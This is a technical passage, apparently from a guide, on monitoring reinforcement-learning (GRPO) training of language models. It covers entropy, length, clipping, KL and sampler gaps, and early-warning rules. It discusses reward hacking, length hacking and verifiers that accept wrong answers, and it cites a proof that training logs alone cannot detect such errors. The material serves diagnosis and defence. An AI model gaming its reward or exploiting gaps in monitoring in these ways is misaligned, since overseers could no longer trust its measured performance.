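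Average entropy depends partly on how much routine text the answers contain. Suppose an answer has 90 routine tokens with an entropy of 0.01 nats each and 10 tokens with an entropy of 1.5 nats each, where the model has a real choice. The average is 0.159 nats. If the model adds 100 tokens of filler at 0.01 nats each, the average drops to 0.085, although the model is as uncertain as before at the ten choice points. The 99th percentile stays at 1.5 nats. Logging a high quantile alongside the average therefore helps distinguish added filler from a loss of real alternatives. A short stretch of garbled text can also raise that quantile, so a high value doesn't always mean the model is choosing among sensible alternatives.

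Measuring entropy separately for correct and wrong samples also helps, provided both sets come from the same questions. Otherwise, most correct samples come from easy questions and most wrong ones from hard questions, so the comparison partly measures difficulty. Yu and colleagues restricted one of their comparisons to questions with at least eight correct and eight wrong samples.

Even so, low entropy alone does not reliably indicate collapse. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, with a small extra reward for predicting the next observation. Every ALFWorld run that combined this reward with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. The agents stayed in predictable situations, predicted them perfectly and completed almost no tasks. But entropy also became very low in runs that did not collapse, reaching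 0.04 nats in one run just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. After the collapses, entropy rose again to between 0.39 and 0.52 nats, so its current value alone would not have revealed the failure.

### Length, cut-off answers and text checks

The most useful length comparison is between correct and wrong answers to the same prompt, averaged over groups that contain both. Averaging across all prompts mixes in differences in prompt difficulty. *DAPO* recommends reading length together with validation accuracy and notes that length can stall or decline for long periods, so a plateau alone does not indicate a fault.

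The length limit distorts these averages. If 40% of answers are cut off at a limit of 8,000 tokens and the rest finish after 3,000 on average, the overall mean is 5,000, no matter how long the cut-off answers would have been. The average for finished answers leaves out the longest answers because they hit the limit. The training library TRL logs both averages and the share of cut-off answers, and a developer needs all three.

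Von Csefalvay also suggests comparing the rewards of cut-off and finished answers. With a verifier, a gap is almost certain, so it is more informative to generate new answers to the same prompts with a higher length limit. If many of them finish correctly, the original limit was too low. If they continue without reaching a result, raising the limit will not help.

Two simple text checks can reveal breakdowns that do not show up in the averages. The repetition rate is the share of responses in which a long sequence of tokens occurs several times, though tables and code can repeat sequences legitimately. The format rate is the share of responses from which the verifier can extract a final answer. A high format rate does not prove that a model is healthy. When Wang replayed a collapsed agent, only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for a healthy agent of the same size. But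 the collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for the healthy one.

### Groups without a learning signal

The share of zero-variance groups (the Advantage Collapse Rate) is most useful when split into all-correct and all-wrong groups. Harder prompts help when many groups are all correct, and easier prompts or more samples help when many are all wrong. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) trained three models on GSM8K and found that the total share grew during training, most visibly for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. Its separate diagnostic for reward hacking also spiked late in training, but the spikes were numerical artefacts that appeared once the model had nearly mastered the training data.

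Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a book chapter, recommends monitoring the standard deviation of the advantages to measure the learning signal. In GRPO, this gives the same information as the share of groups with zero reward variance, $z$. Advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in groups with mixed rewards and 0 in the rest, so the standard deviation for the batch is $\sqrt{1-z}$, or 0.77 when 40% of groups have zero variance. Without GRPO's division by each group's reward standard deviation, it also depends on the success rates.

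If the software measures the share of zero-variance groups after dynamic sampling has filtered them out, the share will always be zero. Additional reward terms can also make this measure miss groups whose answers are all wrong. If a format or length term gives eight wrong answers slightly different rewards, the group no longer has zero variance, and GRPO magnifies the differences when it divides by the standard deviation.

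This appears to be what went wrong in Wang's runs. All-wrong groups were common, and the rewards within them differed mainly because of the prediction reward. Cutting its coefficient to a tenth didn't change the typical size of the advantages or the outcome. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. A single RLOO run with the prediction reward also avoided collapse. To keep the metric meaningful, the software should count groups by correctness alone, before it adds any other reward.

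### Signals from the update

The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose gradients clipping removes. It should be logged separately for the upper and lower bounds, because upper clipping usually lowers entropy and lower clipping usually raises it. Averaging over updates can hide how high it gets. If four updates on one batch clip 0%, 2%, 4% and 6% of tokens, the logged average is 3%, half the final value. If the code takes the old probabilities from the sampler, clipping at the first update probably means that the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities for the same tokens. Normal values differ between methods, and GSPO's is far higher than GRPO's.

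The KL divergence from the reference model measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. A per-token value can also hide the effect of length, since 0.01 nats per token amounts to 2 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000. The usual estimate is $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. A single token can make this estimate jump. For example, a sampled token with probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model contributes 493 nats. When rewards vanish, a KL penalty can also become the main source of the gradient, which Manning describes as a possible contributor to collapse.

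The training code measures the gap between sampler and trainer by recomputing each sampled token's log-probability with the weights that generated it and comparing the result with the sampler's value. The average gap can be small even when one token is far off, as in *LongCat-Next*, so the log should also include the maximum and the share of large gaps. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that this gap often became abnormal before token entropy or the gradient norm did. The gap is therefore a promising early warning, but this timing doesn't prove that it causes the instability, since rising entropy can also widen it.

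The gradient norm tends to show problems late. In Deng and colleagues' search agents, it stayed stable for about 60 steps while correct answers were already becoming less likely. Tracking the probability of a fixed set of correct answers would have given an earlier warning. A very small norm can mean either that the model has mastered its prompts or that it fails at all of them, because the gradient nearly vanishes in both cases. If the software clips the gradient norm, the logged value should be the one from before clipping.

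Another possible signal is the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) tracked in Qwen3-8B at several learning rates. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$, close to the boundary between stable and unstable runs, the similarity stayed near the level of stable runs and rose sharply only around the collapse. For the three learning rates that failed, the number of updates before collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which works out to 320 updates at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A short trial at a low learning rate can therefore end before the failure appears.

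### Early-warning rules and fixed thresholds

Wang tested a warning rule on 14 runs that were not used to set its thresholds. The rule raises an alarm once entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95% and average episode length has reached 95% of the maximum. It warned of all three collapses in the test runs, 73, 53 and 13 steps before success dropped permanently to near zero. It gave at most one false alarm in the 11 healthy runs.

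These error rates are encouraging but very uncertain. A rule that catches only half of all collapses would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three, and one false alarm in 11 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. The condition on prediction accuracy applies only to this kind of reward. The rule also cannot detect a different failure that Wang found in 8-billion-parameter models, where entropy fell but episodes did not reach the length limit.

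Aphale and Liu propose two entropy tests for their fine-tuned programming models. The first flags a model whose entropy is below 0.18 nats before GRPO. The second flags a run whose entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping a 400-step run at that point would save 62.5% of its compute. They chose both thresholds using the same Qwen models they report results on. In the seed they show, neither test flagged the model fine-tuned for 3.8 passes, which had the second-lowest peak. The first test did flag the 1.9-pass model, which scored highest in the final evaluation. It flagged none of the four DeepSeek models, but all four improved, so they can't be used to judge whether the test catches failures.

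Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, propose a rule for stopping once training reward levels off. If $\bar{r}_t$ is the average reward at step $t$ and $k$ is the length of a recent window, they stop when

$$\frac{\bar{r}_t - \bar{r}_{t-k}}{\bar{r}_t - \bar{r}_1} \le \delta$$

The stopping rule uses the ratio of the recent gain in training reward to the total gain since the start. For example, if reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.70 since the start and by 0.01 in the recent window, the ratio is 0.01/0.40 = 0.025. The rule is based on the reward curves of four models, with no reported error rates. Because it uses training reward, it would let a run continue if reward kept rising while held-out accuracy fell.

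Fixed thresholds in practical guides are conventions rather than findings. Von Csefalvay's example code warns when the reward's standard deviation falls below 0.05. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, a group in which one answer's reward differs from the rest has a standard deviation of 0.33. The average would therefore fall below 0.05 only after about 85% of groups had identical rewards and gave no training signal. The code also warns when clipping affects less than 1% of tokens, which is normal with one update per batch. According to the guide, a strong trend in length, up or down, almost always indicates reward hacking, but answers also grew under Dr. GRPO with a verifier while accuracy improved. A developer gets more reliable limits by recording the normal range of each signal in successful runs with the same model, task and settings.

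### From pattern to cause

The table lists common combinations and a test for each. Tests that change training should start from the same checkpoint as an unchanged control run and preferably use several random seeds.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy approaches zero, answers in a group become nearly identical, and pass@k falls below the starting model's | Entropy collapse | Hold entropy near an earlier value and see whether pass@k recovers |
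| Entropy falls much faster with several updates per batch, with many tokens clipped at the upper bound | Upper clipping | Raise only the upper bound |
| More groups are all correct and training reward is near its maximum | The prompts have become too easy | Add harder prompts and see whether held-out accuracy rises again |
| More groups are all wrong | The prompts are too hard, or the verifier fails to read correct answers | Sample many more answers to some prompts and check the extracted results by hand |
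| Wrong answers lengthen relative to correct ones on the same prompts | Averaging per answer | Change only the averaging rule |
| Reward and length rise together, but independent ratings do not improve at matched length | Length hacking | Remove the reward's length preference and repeat the ratings |
| The sampler–trainer gap grows before entropy or the gradient norm changes | Numerical mismatch, or outdated weights in the sampler | Use higher precision or update the sampler more often |
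| Correct answers lose probability while reward rises | Penalties on wrong answers that resemble correct ones | Make one update and measure the same correct answers again |
| Format is perfect, actions repeat and success is near zero | An extra reward dominates the all-wrong groups | Remove that reward or the division by the standard deviation |
| Training reward rises while held-out accuracy falls | Overfitting, or a reward that accepts wrong answers | Test on new problems and check accepted answers by hand |

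### Three kinds of length growth

Before changing the training code, a developer can use the logs to check whether averaging per answer is making wrong answers longer. For each mixed group, the developer computes the two sums derived earlier, $\sum A_i |o_i|$ for equal token weights and $-\sum A_i / |o_i|$ for GRPO's averaging. A positive sum favours longer answers. If the equal-weight sums are mostly negative and the GRPO sums mostly positive, the averaging rule is probably responsible. To confirm this, the developer can switch to a constant divisor and keep everything else the same, including the division by the standard deviation. If the averaging rule was the cause, the wrong answers should then stop getting longer.

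In length hacking, reward increases with length among answers to the same prompt. A regression slope over all groups measures this:

$$b = \frac{\sum (|o_i| - \bar{\ell})(R_i - \bar{R})}{\sum (|o_i| - \bar{\ell})^2}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ and $\bar{R}$ are the average length and reward in each answer's own group. If $b$ is 0.001, an extra 100 tokens are associated with 0.1 more reward. Longer answers may really be better, so a positive slope does not prove hacking. The developer can collect answers of similar length from an early and a late checkpoint and have a judge that played no part in the reward choose between them. Matching lengths matters because the judge may also prefer long answers. If the late answers win only when they are longer, most of the apparent improvement came from length. GR3's results show that a reward can keep improving without the extra length.

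If the added reasoning is useful, held-out accuracy should fall when the model has to use less of it. Evaluators can test this by stopping the reasoning at several points and asking for a final answer each time, or by training versions of the model with different mild length penalties. Both tests are fairer than just lowering the token limit, because an answer cut off before its final result fails even if the missing text was padding. Nohara and colleagues trained with different length penalties and often found the highest accuracy at a medium length. Some of the added length can therefore be useful even when the rest is not, and a test at a single shorter length could miss this.

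These causes can also occur one after another in the same run, as they seem to have in the GRPO run that Liu and colleagues compared with Dr. GRPO. The tests above should therefore compare checkpoints from the period in question, not only the first and last.

### The breakdown of a Clip-Cov run

The breakdown that Yu and colleagues saw when training Qwen2.5-7B with Clip-Cov shows why it is necessary to monitor several signals. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Over the same interval, answers grew until they reached the token limit, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The paper's main results list 72.8% accuracy for the step-3,600 checkpoint and don't explain the difference, but the drop is large with either figure.

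The verifier rewarded only a correct boxed answer. If 1% of training answers contained a box, about 92% of groups of eight would contain none, and every answer in those groups would earn zero. This fits Yu and colleagues' report that most updates around the breakdown had no difference in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. The lack of a signal explains why the run did not recover, but not why a model that had been solving most of the problems suddenly stopped.

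The paper reports only that the changes coincided, and its accuracy figures are 400 steps apart, so it does not show which signal changed first. Answers may have grown longer until the limit cut off the final result, or the model may have stopped ending its responses with a boxed answer and kept writing until it reached the limit.

The format rate among finished answers could separate these two explanations. If it stayed high while more answers reached the limit, growing length was probably the cause. If finished answers also increasingly lacked boxes, the format damage came first or at least developed independently. Logging repetition, the gradient norm and the sampler–trainer gap at every step might also have revealed an earlier disturbance. Since this was a single run, the failure may have been due to chance rather than to Clip-Cov.

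### What the training record cannot show

All of these metrics can look healthy if the reward and the evaluation share a flaw. A programming verifier may accept code that fails on inputs its tests don't cover. If the held-out problems use equally weak tests, training reward and measured accuracy will both rise as the model produces more such code.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this case for verifiers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of answers the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, true accuracy is

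$$p \, (1 - q)$$

If $p$ rises from 60% to 80% while $q$ rises from 10% to 40%, the reward increases by 20 points, but true accuracy falls from 54% to 48%.

They also prove that no monitor can reliably detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts from the training record if the verifier is its only source of information about correctness. Two cases can have the same prompts, model and verifier, but differ in whether all the accepted answers are correct. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training is equally likely to produce any given set of answers, gradients and entropy curves. An alarm based on this record will therefore go off equally often whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, and logging more of the same data doesn't change that.

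The proof leaves open the possibility of detection by someone who reads the answers, because that person adds knowledge about correctness that the record lacks. Moya and colleagues call such checks audits. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, provided the auditor recognises it. If only 0.1% are wrong, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction using audit labels reversed the decline in correctness.
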